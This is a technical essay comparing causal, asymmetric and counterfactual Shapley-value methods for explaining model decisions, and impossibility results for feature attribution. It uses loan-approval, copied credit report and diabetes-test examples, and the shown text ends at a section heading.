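The two credit reports in earlier examples always agreed, for reasons we left open. Suppose now that the second agency copies its report from the first and the lender reads only the copy. Let X₁ be the original report and X₂ the copy, with 1 for good and 0 for bad, so the model is f = X₂. Good and bad reports are equally common. The applicant's reports are both good, so the point of interest is (1, 1) and the lender accepts her.

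If she changes only the entry for X₁ on her application form, the decision stays the same, because the model doesn't use that entry. But if the first agency had given her a bad report, the second would have copied it and the lender would have rejected her. Calculating a score that reflects this second fact requires a description of how the features affect one another.

### Direct and total effects

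A *structural causal model* gives that description as a set of equations. Each equation makes one variable a function of its direct causes, or *parents*, and of a *noise* term that stands for everything outside the model. Here the equations are

X₁ = N₁, X₂ = X₁, Y = X₂,

where N₁ is a fair coin toss and Y is the decision. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its effect gives the *causal graph*, X₁ → X₂ → Y.

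The *do-operator* represents an intervention. The intervention do(X₁ = 0) replaces the equation for X₁ with the constant 0 and keeps the other equations, so X₂ and Y also become 0. The intervention do(X₂ = 0) also gets the applicant rejected but leaves X₁ at 1, because X₂ is a copy of X₁ and changing it does not affect X₁.

The *total effect* of a feature is the change in the output when we intervene on the feature and let the change spread to the other features it causes. The *direct effect* is the change in the output when we hold the other features fixed. For this applicant, X₂ has both effects on the decision, while X₁ has a total effect but no direct one.

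### Three scores for one decision

Marginal SHAP measures direct effects, because it draws the unfixed features without regard to the fixed ones. Tom Heskes and three co-authors replace its value function in *Causal Shapley Values* with

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

which lets an intervention on the features in S change the others.

| Features fixed at 1 | Marginal v | Causal v |
|---|---|---|
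| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X₁ | 1/2 | 1 |
| X₂ | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal game, fixing X₁ never changes the value and fixing X₂ always adds 1/2, so X₁, the unread report, again scores 0 and X₂ scores 0.5. In the causal game, each report adds 1/2 if it is fixed first and nothing if it is fixed second, so each scores 0.25. *Asymmetric Shapley values* use only orders in which causes come before their effects. The only such order here is X₁ then X₂, so X₁ gets 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 and X₂ gets 1 − 1 = 0.

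The marginal and causal scores, like marginal and conditional SHAP, come from applying the same rule to different games, so Shapley's axioms give no reason to prefer one over the other. The symmetry axiom does distinguish the causal scores from the asymmetric ones. The two reports are interchangeable in the causal game, so symmetry requires equal scores for them, but the asymmetric scores give the two reports different values.

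Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum arrived at marginal scores by separating a person's true features from the values entered into a program. Heskes and colleagues treat the two as the same because they want to credit root causes whose influence is mostly indirect, such as genetic markers.

### Giving up symmetry

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige argue for dropping the symmetry axiom when one feature is known to cause another. Their value function conditions on the fixed features, so symmetry splits credit equally between features that carry identical information about the output. They say we might prefer to give all the credit to one of these features if it fully determines the other.

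One proposal keeps efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom, and allows any weights on the orders in which features arrive. It states that these three axioms characterise the resulting family of scores, but excluding negative weights requires a further condition. For example, with two features, weights of 2 and −1 on the two orders also satisfy all three axioms.

Even when the causal graph is known, the analyst must still choose which feature orders to use. The *distal* approach puts causes first and favours root causes, while the *proximate* approach puts effects first and favours the features closest to the output. In the credit example, the proximate approach gives 0 and 0.5, the same scores as marginal SHAP. The analyst can therefore move the entire score from one report to the other by switching approaches, without changing any causal assumptions.

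The two approaches suit different purposes. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before all other features in the ordering. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model uses. When they examine discrimination in college admissions, they reverse the order. Gender may influence which department people apply to, and some departments are harder to get into. If we regard this indirect effect of gender as fair, we should put department first, so that gender gets credit only for what department does not already explain.

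The method has the practical advantage of accepting partial knowledge. The census test assumed only that four features precede the other eight. But the scores can change substantially when given an ordering that carries no causal information. *Causal Shapley Values* gives the example of a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent features is on. If the output is 1 and we know nothing about the order, each feature scores 1/4. If we add that the first feature precedes the second but has no effect on it, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 1/2.

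### Correlation with different causes

The original asymmetric scores also rely on conditional averages, which cannot distinguish causes from correlates. Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on four causal structures that produce the same data. If we apply their results to a lender that reads only the second report, the first report gets the following scores, out of a total of 0.5.

| Why the reports agree | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
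|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second copies the first | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The first copies the second | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Both copy a third source | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Each influences the other | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the causal scores credit the first report exactly when changing it would change the second. The asymmetric scores are wrong in the third row, where the order is unknown and both reports merely reflect a common source.

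The method also divides each score into direct and indirect parts. When the second agency copies the first, the original report's score of 0.25 is entirely indirect and the copy's is entirely direct. An auditor could use this division to show that a lender never reads a feature, and still report how much that feature influences the decision through other features.

It is less clear whether people find such scores more natural. Heskes and colleagues trained a model of bicycle rentals in Washington and compared its predictions for a day in October and one in December. Both days were about 13 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal scores attribute both predictions to temperature. They don't reflect that 13 degrees is cold for October and warm for December, so season pushes one prediction up and the other down. Causal scores give credit to both season and temperature,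 and asymmetric scores give most of it to season. The researchers cite psychological theories of explanation to defend causal scores, but concede that some theories favour the root cause when events follow one another in time, and that user studies are still needed.

### From the model's output to the real outcome

The value function in *Causal Shapley Values* requires a runnable model. *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) extends it to outcomes that can't be computed on demand, such as whether a streaming service's customers stay. Its *do-Shapley values* use v(S) = E[Y | do(x_S)], where Y can be the real outcome. If Y is a model's output, the two methods agree, so both reports in the credit example again get 0.25.

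They prove that do-Shapley values are the only scores with four properties:

- *Perfect assignment*: the scores add up to the expected outcome when every feature is set to its observed value, measured from the average outcome.
- *Causal irrelevance*: a feature scores zero if setting it never changes the distribution of the outcome, whatever values the other features are set to.
- *Causal symmetry*: two features score the same if setting either one always has the same effect.
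- *Causal approximation*: for every set of features, the sum of their scores approximates the expected outcome of setting those features, in a weighted least-squares sense.

The approximation axiom introduces a value function by specifying E[Y | do(x_S)] as the quantity to approximate. Jung and colleagues nevertheless stress that, unlike most theorems about the Shapley value, theirs does not fix a value function in advance. Someone who prefers marginal scores could replace that expression with the marginal average and make the same argument. The irrelevance axiom is a stronger justification for the method, because its meaning does not depend on any score and conditional scores violate it.

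Estimating these values from records requires a causal graph that meets certain conditions. One sufficient condition is that no chain of hidden common causes links a feature to anything it directly affects. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) also assumes that every combination of values has a positive probability. The copied report violates this assumption because no applicant has a good original and a bad copy. If Y were repayment, we could not learn from the files what happens when the two reports disagree.

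### But-for causes that spread

The first version of the 2021 preprint applied the same idea to but-for causes. When the causal model is known, Viswanathan and Zick intervene on a set of features and let the effects spread, so their value function measures total effects. The point reached after the effects have spread must also be a *feasible action*. In their example, an applicant can raise her balance, raise her credit score or raise both a little, but cannot add a billion dollars to her account.

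Causal links between features can change the causes of our original applicant's rejection. Suppose a balance of 400,000 would also raise her credit score to 750. Changing Bank alone then satisfies the lender's third rule, and the but-for causes become {Bank}, {Age, Purpose} and {Age, Credit}. Bank's responsibility rises from 1/2 to 1, and its Shapley-Shubik score rises from 0.25 to 0.583. Its Holler-Packel score falls from 0.25 to 0.125 because Bank now belongs to one cause instead of two.

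The causal model also changes which of the two matching reports count as causes. With direct effects, the only cause was {X₂} if the reports could disagree and {X₁, X₂} if they had to agree. When changes spread and every input is feasible, {X₁} and {X₂} are each a cause. When changes spread but the reports must agree, only {X₁} is a cause, because changing the copy alone would make it differ from the original. This last result is realistic, but it gives a responsibility of 1 to a report the lender never reads and 0 to the one it does.

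Later versions let each feature change separately, which requires no causal model and still captures direct effects. A reason for this already appears in the first version, where Viswanathan and Zick expect people to know something about how the features relate to one another but little about how the features affect the model's output. An explanation therefore most needs to supply the direct effects.

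### One observed outcome

Averages over the noise can misdescribe a single case. Suppose the second agency miscopies the first report for 10% of people, turning good into bad or bad into good. If we set the first report to bad, a randomly chosen person has a 10% chance of a good copy. But our applicant's two reports agree, so the agency made no error in her case. If her first report had been bad, her copy would certainly have been bad too.

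Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022) build a score on this kind of reasoning in *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*. They compare an observed outcome with a reference, such as the same measurement a week earlier. They infer the noise from what happened, then return a set of features to their reference values, keep the noise fixed, and calculate what the outcome would have been. The value of the set is the resulting change in the outcome, and the Shapley value divides the total change among the features.

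Their example is a system that crashes when its load, 0.5X₁ + 0.4X₂ + 0.9X₃, reaches 0.9. All three inputs went from 0 to 1 and the system crashed. Undoing the crash requires resetting X₃ together with X₁ or X₂, so their formula gives X₃ a score of 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each. In the terms used for rejected applicants, the but-for causes are {X₁, X₃} and {X₂, X₃}, and the score is the Shapley-Shubik index with the reference as the only permitted alternative. In the copied-report example, both reports score 0.5 when the reference is (0, 0).

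Sharma and colleagues prove that the score satisfies counterfactual versions of the four do-Shapley properties, but not that it is the only score that does. Under the efficiency axiom, the scores add up to only the change caused by the features. If the noise also differed between the two dates, the scores do not add up to the observed change, so a badly chosen reference leaves part of the event unexplained.

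They tested the score on simulated records from a system that matches advertisements to searches, and checked how often it ranked the right search category first. It almost always did when the supply of advertisements had changed, and it did in 70–80% of cases when the number of searches had changed. Neither SHAP nor do-Shapley values exceeded 50%. However, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of counterfactuals, because the new score used a separate model for each category, while the other two methods used one model of the overall total, which predicted less accurately.

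### What a feature adds of its own

A feature that only passes on information from another feature arguably contributes nothing. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with three trains. Train A is late and delays train B, which delays train C. If we ask how much less late C would have been had B arrived on time, we also blame B for A's delay. We can instead ask how much delay B added to what it inherited from A.

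The *intrinsic causal contribution* handles this by substituting the structural equations into one another until the outcome depends only on noise terms. Each feature gets credit for the uncertainty that its own noise term explains. The Shapley value averages this credit over the orders in which the noise terms can become known. In the credit example, the decision depends only on N₁, because the second report is a copy of the first and has no noise of its own. The first report therefore accounts for all of the variance of 1/4, and the second for none.

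This ranking matches that of the asymmetric scores, but the intrinsic contribution measures how much of the variation across applicants begins at each feature, not anything specific to the applicant at (1, 1). It also excludes influence that a feature could have had but normally doesn't. Janzing and colleagues give the example of the driver of a bank's money van, who could affect the bank's revenue by stealing the money. An ordinary intervention includes that possibility, while the intrinsic contribution includes it only to the extent that such thefts happen.

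The score depends on choices that data may not settle. If the analyst leaves the first report out of the model, the copy becomes a starting point and gets all the credit. Even the correct graph does not determine the score. Suppose that, for each record, an unseen fair coin decides whether Y is the same as X or its opposite. The records look the same as they would if Y were a separate coin toss, yet the entropy version of the score gives X 1/2 bit in the first case and zero in the second. Janzing and colleagues defend the difference by comparing Y to an encrypted message, to which the original text contributed even if no one has the key. Jung and colleagues object that the score violates causal symmetry and say they know of no axioms that characterise it.

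### A feature that only corrects for another

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, found a case in which causal Shapley values still look wrong. A doctor tests patients for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, and some of them have ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. Glucose follows the equation

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes, and U is noise. Breakfast has no connection with diabetes. But a good model uses it, because it helps to interpret the glucose reading. A reading of 115 means about a 90% chance of diabetes in someone who ate nothing, and well under 1% in someone who ate an average breakfast.

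Breakfast and diabetes both raise glucose, so among people with the same glucose reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes. In ordinary Shapley values, a large breakfast therefore counts against diabetes, which a careless reader could mistake for a health benefit. Statisticians call a variable like C a *suppressor* because it is used to remove noise from another variable.

Causal Shapley values also give C a negative relevance. If C changes and glucose responds, the model's correction cancels the rise, so the total effect of breakfast on the prediction is zero. But in half of the orders, G comes first, which represents an artificial situation where someone has set the patient's glucose by hand. Changing C then cannot change glucose, so the correction moves the prediction. C's misleading credit comes entirely from these orders.

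The remedy in *cc-Shapley*, short for "causal context", is to observe the feature of interest and intervene only on the others. In place of the usual added value, each set S of other features contributes

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

Intervening on glucose breaks its link with diabetes (Y), so breakfast (C) carries no information about Y in any context and scores zero. Glucose keeps a positive relevance, which includes the accuracy gained from knowing about breakfast. Martin and Haufe find that do-Shapley values and the intrinsic causal contribution give both features zero, because diabetes affects glucose and not the reverse. Asymmetric scores, adapted to explain the disease instead of the model, handle this example correctly but can give zero to an informative feature when another feature lies between it and the disease.

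A drawback of cc-Shapley values is that they satisfy neither efficiency nor symmetry in general, because they treat the feature of interest differently from its context. The objection to causal Shapley values also depends on what we want to explain. A nonzero score for breakfast would mislead a doctor looking for signs of diabetes, but a score of zero would mislead an engineer who wants to know which features the model uses, since the model does lower its prediction when C rises and G stays the same.

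### Two wider sets of criteria

Most of these scores start from Shapley's axioms or modify them. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, begin with what an explanation of an event should do, and set out three requirements:

- *Causal admissibility*: a variable scores zero if, given what we observed, changing it could not alter the outcome under any setting of the other variables.
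- *Explanatory power*: a variable has a nonzero score whenever any admissible score would give it one.
- *Normality*: between two otherwise identical situations, a cause that pushes the outcome up scores higher where it is more abnormal.

The third requirement draws on Daniel Kahneman's work on how people explain events. Oxygen and lightning may both be necessary for a forest fire, but people mention the lightning because oxygen is always there.

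Their own score, which they also call a counterfactual Shapley value, replaces a set of features with the values of a randomly drawn person, lets the change spread through the causal model, and averages the effect on the outcome. They prove it satisfies admissibility, normality and a weaker form of explanatory power that allows exceptions in a negligible share of causal models. For the copied report, it gives 0.25 each.

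These criteria conflict with the null feature axiom. In the earlier example, the lender accepts anyone with high credit or a large balance, and the applicant has high credit and a small balance. Bank belongs to no but-for cause. But her balance would have mattered if her credit had been low, so admissibility permits a nonzero score for Bank, and the score of Lee and colleagues is −1/8, the same as SHAP's. The strong form of explanatory power then requires every acceptable score to give Bank a nonzero value. Normality also rules out every index computed only from but-for causes, since these indices don't account for how common each value is. Someone who wants to know what could have changed this decision has good reason to reject both requirements.

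Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, raise the opposite objection, that but-for tests miss causes. Their Old Boys' Club Bank checks the credit score of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she were a man, the bank would still have rejected her for her credit, and if her credit were good, it would still have rejected her for her gender. Neither feature passes the test alone, even though the bank rejected her for her gender and never looked at her credit.

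Testing sets of features yields {Gender, Credit} as the only but-for cause, so every index scores the two equally. Urbaniak and colleagues want gender to rank higher. They point out that Alice would get the loan if she were a man and it remained true that she had not failed a credit check. Their score, *probabilistic causal impact*, tests whether a candidate cause was necessary and whether it was sufficient while holding various other variables at their actual values. It averages the results over many choices of which variables to hold fixed. The score ranks Alice's gender above her credit, but the ranking reverses if no variables are held fixed.

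They require a method to be based on interventions, to account for which causal routes were active in the particular case, to handle many kinds of variables, and to be practical to compute. They judge that SHAP fails the first two requirements, and that causal Shapley values only partly meet the first and fail the second.

But an outsider cannot see the order of a program's checks. If the bank checked credit first, and looked at gender only if the credit was good, its answers would be the same but the roles of gender and credit in Alice's rejection would be reversed. Reaching the verdict that Urbaniak and colleagues want therefore requires a model of the bank's procedure. That verdict could matter a great deal in a discrimination case, where a court can demand the procedure. For Alice's next application, the tie is more useful, because changing either feature alone would not get her approved.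 The score also depends on how the analyst weights the choices of what to hold fixed, so it still requires judgement.

### When nobody knows the graph

The methods differ in how much they ask the analyst to know.

| Score | Original report, copy | Causal knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0, 0.5 | none |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 0.5, 0 | which features come before which, at least in part |
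| Causal Shapley | 0.25, 0.25 | a partial order, and whether common causes or mutual influence explain the remaining correlations |
| do-Shapley | 0.25, 0.25 | the graph, including hidden common causes |
| cc-Shapley, with the decision as Y | 0.25, 0.25 | the graph, with no hidden common causes |
| Counterfactual-Shapley, reference (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | the graph and the equations |
| Intrinsic contribution, share of variance | 100%, 0% | the graph and the equations |

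Frye and colleagues call it "exceedingly rare" to know the full causal model in machine learning, where datasets often have hundreds or thousands of features. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) allows the model to come from expert knowledge or from an algorithm that learns it from data, but Frye and colleagues report that such algorithms vary widely in performance. Lee and colleagues point out that data almost never determine a structural causal model. In their experiments, data from interventions gave only upper and lower bounds on their score.

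A mistake about the graph can matter as much as the choice of method. If the analyst wrongly believes that the first agency copies the second, the original report's causal Shapley value falls from 0.25 to 0 and its asymmetric Shapley value falls from 0.5 to 0. The analyst cannot detect the mistake from the files, because the two reports agree either way. Defenders of these methods can answer that ignoring causal relations is also a choice, and that some facts about causation are beyond dispute, such as that people's education does not change their age.

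That answer is convincing when the question is about total effects, but an auditor who asks only which features the lender's model uses does not need a graph. A graph is needed when an applicant asks what would have happened if something in her life had been different. In that case, it seems better to compute the scores under each plausible graph than to pick one. If it is unclear whether larger balances raise credit scores, the rejected applicant can learn that Bank's responsibility is 1 under one graph and 1/2 under the other.

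## Do the standard axioms make a score informative about a complex model?

A causal graph can determine which changes a score should count, but the user still has to draw conclusions from the score. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that her credit score contributed −0.4 to its decision. She wants to know whether a higher credit score would get her the loan. An auditor might want to know whether the model depends on a feature it shouldn't use. Both questions have right answers, but neither question appears in the standard axioms.

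### Opposite answers behind the same score

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, if the class of models is moderately rich. Neural networks easily meet this condition. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average or baseline value. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

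For example, suppose two lenders look only at credit, which comes in five equally common bands, and the applicant is in the middle band. A conventional lender accepts only the top two bands. A payday lender accepts only the bottom two, because it wants customers whom banks turn away. Both reject her, and both accept 40% of the population. SHAP gives zero to the features that neither lender reads, so by completeness Credit must score 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 at both. Yet better credit could get her a loan only from the conventional lender.

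Suppose a rule answers "yes, raising credit would help" with a probability that depends only on the scores. Its *sensitivity* is its lowest probability of a yes among models where yes is correct, and its *specificity* is its lowest probability of a no among models where no is correct. Guessing yes with probability q, whatever the scores, gives a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which add up to 1. No rule based on the scores can exceed that total, because the two lenders produce identical scores and the rule must therefore answer yes with the same probability for both.

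The general construction is similar. We can change any model's output near the applicant in any way, as long as her own output stays the same, and then adjust the output for people far from her to restore the average. If the combined change depends on only one feature, the change's own score is zero, so by linearity adding it to a larger model changes none of that model's scores. This requires a model class flexible enough to change in one region and not in another, and a population with enough people outside the region. Linear models are not flexible enough. For f = βx, marginal SHAP gives β(x − E[X]), so anyone who knows that the applicant is above average can read the sign of β from her score.

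Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three tasks: describing a model's local behaviour, finding spurious features, and *recourse* (telling people what they could change to get a better outcome). In their experiments with trained neural networks, standard methods also often performed close to random guessing.

The theorem limits how much anyone can infer from a method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Some later work misstates it. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata, but SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity.

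The theorem does not cover the six indices based on but-for causes, because their value function takes a maximum over permitted changes, which is not linear in the model's output. Even so, these indices cannot be used to do better than guessing whether *raising* credit would help at the two lenders, although this is an inference from the definitions and not a result in the paper. {Credit} is the only but-for cause at both lenders, so every index gives the same scores for both, and responsibility gives Credit a 1. The indices do reliably indicate whether some permitted change to Credit belongs to a minimal way of flipping the decision. If the user permits only increases, Credit scores 1 at the conventional lender and 0 at the payday lender, so the score then indicates whether raising credit would help.

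### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly for that task. Our applicant could enter the two higher credit bands and see whether the decision changes.

When there are too many possible changes to try, she can sample them. If at least 5% of the permitted changes would win approval, 59 random queries will find one with about 95% probability, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. The number of queries does not depend on the model's complexity or number of features. If all 59 fail, successful changes are probably rare, but some may still exist.

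The disadvantage is that each new question needs new queries. Feature scores are appealing partly because one can compute them once and use them for many purposes. The theorem gives good reason to doubt that a single score can do this for a complex model. It is also a reason to prefer scores whose value function already contains the question, as the feasible set does for but-for causes.

We also can't answer questions about the world by querying a model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that give importance to suppressors, which are features with no statistical association with the target. But-for causation presumably does the same, since changing only the breakfast entry in the diabetes example could flip the diagnosis.

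### Equally good models that disagree

So far the model has been fixed. In practice a lender retrains its model, and the new one may rank the features differently while predicting just as well. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance and define three properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j scores higher than k in that model.
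- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model.
- It is *complete* if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to a total, so "decisive" is a clearer name.

They assume the *Rashomon property*, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, one model scores the first higher and another model scores the second higher. They prove that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and decisive at once. Suppose a decisive ranking puts the first feature above the second. Because the ranking is also stable, it does so for every model, including the one that scores the second feature higher, so it is not faithful to that model. The same argument applies if the ranking puts the second feature above the first.

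The two credit reports that always agree are a simple example. One training run produces a model that uses only the first report, f = x₁, and another produces g = x₂. Both make the same prediction for every real applicant. For someone with two good reports, marginal SHAP gives the reports scores of 0.5 and 0 under f, but 0 and 0.5 under g. Caraker and colleagues describe a more realistic case, a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, whose correlation is typically about 0.7 to 0.85 in absolute value. Over 20 training runs, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

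How much more a model relies on one of two correlated features depends on how it is trained. In gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, the feature chosen first absorbs most of the shared signal. The researchers derive an importance ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) for correlation ρ, which is 5.26 when ρ is 0.9. When they counted how often actual trees used each feature at that correlation, the ratio was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. Random forests train their trees independently, so the ratio approaches 1 as trees are added.

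They sum up the theorem as "pick two", but their definitions leave fewer options. Faithfulness to the first model requires ranking the first feature above the second, and faithfulness to the second model requires the reverse. A fixed ranking cannot do both, whether or not it is decisive about other pairs, so allowing ties does not make it faithful as they define the term. Ties do make a weaker property possible, that the ranking never puts a feature above one that some model scores higher. A fixed ranking can have this property if it ties every pair on which good models disagree.

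Their practical proposal comes close to this. It averages each feature's importance over separately trained models and reports a tie when the difference between two features is too small to distinguish from training noise. They recommend at least 25 models, which they say brings the rate of reversals below 1%. The tie is informative about what models of this kind learn from the data, but it would be wrong as an account of f, which does not use the second report.

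The theorem applies to the cause-based indices because its proof does not depend on how the scores are computed. Caraker and colleagues do not discuss these indices, but the credit report example shows that the indices can have the Rashomon property. If every input is permitted, responsibility gives the first report 1 and the second 0 under f, and the reverse under g. If the feasible set contains only inputs on which the reports agree, both reports score 1/2 under both models. In general, if a score depends only on a model's outputs on feasible inputs, it must be the same for any two models that agree on all those inputs.

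Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each report under both models for the same reason. The two models no longer receive the same scores when the features are not perfectly correlated. For standardised features with a correlation of 0.8, Rozenfeld's formula gives scores of 0.6 and 0.4 at the input (1, 1) for f, and 0.4 and 0.6 for g. Caraker and colleagues likewise find that conditional scores do not avoid the impossibility when the features have equal causal effects.

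Whether instability is a fault depends on who uses the scores. Caraker and colleagues warn that the reason the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give for a refusal could change with the random seed used in training. But the model changes too, and an applicant wants the reason for the decision she actually received. Caraker and colleagues themselves say that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. They also call audits for proxy discrimination a coin flip across training seeds. That matters to an auditor approving a lender's training procedure, but much less to one examining the single model in use.

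In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) make stability an axiom. They require explanations to change little when the input, the model or the population changes slightly. They also require that, when two features become redundant, deleting one copy's score leaves the same explanation as merging the copies and explaining the result. This requirement is hard to combine with completeness. If the two copies of the credit report are merged, the merged report scores 0.5. If the axiom holds whichever copy is deleted, each copy must have scored 0.5 before the merge, for a total of 1, but completeness requires a total of 0.5.

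### What linearity hides

The proof about the conventional and payday lenders relied on adding something to a model without changing its scores. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, trace several negative results about the Shapley value to this possibility. The set of games whose Shapley values are all zero is very large, and because the Shapley value is linear, adding any of them to another game leaves that game's Shapley values unchanged.

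In a simple game with two features, a set is worth 1 if it contains exactly one of them and 0 otherwise. Whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other then subtracts 1, so both Shapley values are zero. In a second game, each feature adds 1/2 regardless of the other.

| Game | Neither | Credit only | Bank only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Plus half the zero-score game | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
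| Minus half the zero-score game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three games give Credit and Bank a Shapley value of 1/2. The second row represents our applicant's rejection by the lenient lender, which she can reverse by changing either feature. The third represents her rejection by the simpler lender, which she can reverse only by changing both. These situations are very different for her, so the criticism extends to the Shapley-Shubik index. Applying the other indices to the same two rejections shows which ones score them differently.

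| Index, score of each feature | Either change is enough | Both changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1 | 0.5 |
| Holler-Packel | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Banzhaf | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Johnston | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The Banzhaf index is also linear in the value function. The Holler-Packel index is nonlinear but still fails here because it does not depend on the sizes of causes, so nonlinearity alone does not make an index informative.

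No list of n scores can preserve everything in a value function, which has a separate number for each of 2ⁿ sets. With 20 features, the games with zero Shapley values form a space of 1,048,556 dimensions. Linear scores are special because they always lose the same part of the game, however large that part becomes.

Li and colleagues judge rankings by adding features in ranked order and summing the value of the set after each addition, so a ranking does better if it raises the value quickly. They prove that with three or more features, the best orders can change even when all the Shapley values stay the same. Suppose feature 1 is worth 5 and feature 2 is worth 4, but together they are worth only 5, and feature 3 always adds 1. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 1. Adding the features in that order gives 5 + 5 + 6 = 16. The order 1, 3, 2 gives 5 + 6 + 6 = 17, because feature 2 adds nothing once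 feature 1 is present. A random search also found two four-player games where the Shapley ranking is the best possible for each game but the worst possible for their sum.

Their replacement approximates the game by a formula in which each feature has a fixed effect. It chooses a constant b and scores x₁, …, xₙ to minimise

(Σ |b + Σ xᵢ − v(S)|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where the outer sum runs over all sets S and the inner one over the features i in S. With p = 2, this is least squares and gives the Banzhaf value. A larger p puts more weight on the worst errors, and in the limit only the largest error counts. For p above 1, the method treats interchangeable features equally, never gives a negative score to a feature that never lowers the value, and ignores constants added to the game. It also satisfies *consistency*: a feature that always adds the same amount c scores c and leaves the other scores alone.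 The method gives up efficiency and, except at p = 2, linearity. At p = 1 it can violate consistency.

The replacement does not help with the small examples above. With two features, every p above 1 gives the Banzhaf value, so the lenient and the simpler lender still look the same. In the three-feature game, feature 3 always adds 1, so by consistency it scores 1. The other two features score what they would without it, 3 and 2. These scores equal the Shapley values, so they give the same inferior ranking.

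The results were better on larger problems. Li and colleagues explained small tree ensembles trained on 12 datasets and compared six nonlinear methods with eleven linear ones. A nonlinear method had the highest average on ten datasets, though its lead was less than 2% on six of these, and no method was best on every dataset. A method scores well on this measure by finding features that raise the output quickly, which is not the same as finding what would have changed a decision. In the three-feature game, giving feature 2 some credit is reasonable if the aim is to recognise that it could have substituted for feature 1.

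### How much do the axioms leave open?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object to the other axioms and keep linearity. They argue that completeness, linearity and a zero score for features the model ignores are so restrictive that all methods satisfying them produce similar scores. For a smooth model f, any such method gives

φ(x, f) = ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R),

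where x′ is the baseline, ∇f(x) is the list of slopes at x, and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. The first term is therefore each feature's slope times its distance from the baseline. R is the part of the model that a straight-line approximation misses. To bound its scores, they assume that a small change in the model's outputs changes the scores only slightly. The bound is then proportional to the number of features and to the model's greatest curvature.

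For a linear model, R is zero and all the methods agree exactly. For a strongly curved model, the bound can be too large to be useful, and the methods can disagree completely. For example, the function f = 0.1 sin(100(x₁ − x₂)) only has outputs between −0.1 and 0.1. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives scores of 10 and −10, while the baseline Shapley value gives about −0.05 and 0.05. Both methods satisfy all three axioms, but they give each feature scores of opposite sign. Integrated Gradients does not meet the condition behind the bound, because it can give very large scores even when the model's outputs are small.

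The claim that the axioms hardly separate methods is therefore convincing for nearly linear models but not for complex ones. It also has little bearing on cause-based indices, because the theorem requires a smooth output and scores that add up to the output's change from a baseline. A yes-or-no decision scored by its but-for causes meets neither condition.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau then choose how to score the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside it. Any continuous model is approximately a weighted sum of these, so by linearity its scores are the corresponding sums of the simple models' scores. In the paper's introductory example, each feature gets credit if its value lies within the box's range for that feature, scaled by the box's width in the other direction. For a model with two features between 0 and 1, the first feature's score is then the model's average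 output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies evenly.

With this choice, a model that accepts everybody outputs 1 everywhere, so both features score 1 although neither can change the output. Other starting scores for the boxes lead to other methods, including several existing ones. The approach moves the disagreement to very simple models, where people may find it easier to judge, but does not settle it.

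They also cite a theorem that explains why linear scores lose so much information about a model. If a score is linear and changes only slightly when the model's outputs change slightly, it is a weighted sum (strictly, an integral) of those outputs, with weights that do not depend on the model. Two models with the same weighted sums therefore get the same scores, even if their outputs differ at particular inputs. By contrast, a single input that flips the decision is enough to change the maximum in the value function for but-for causes.

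### Scores for sets of features

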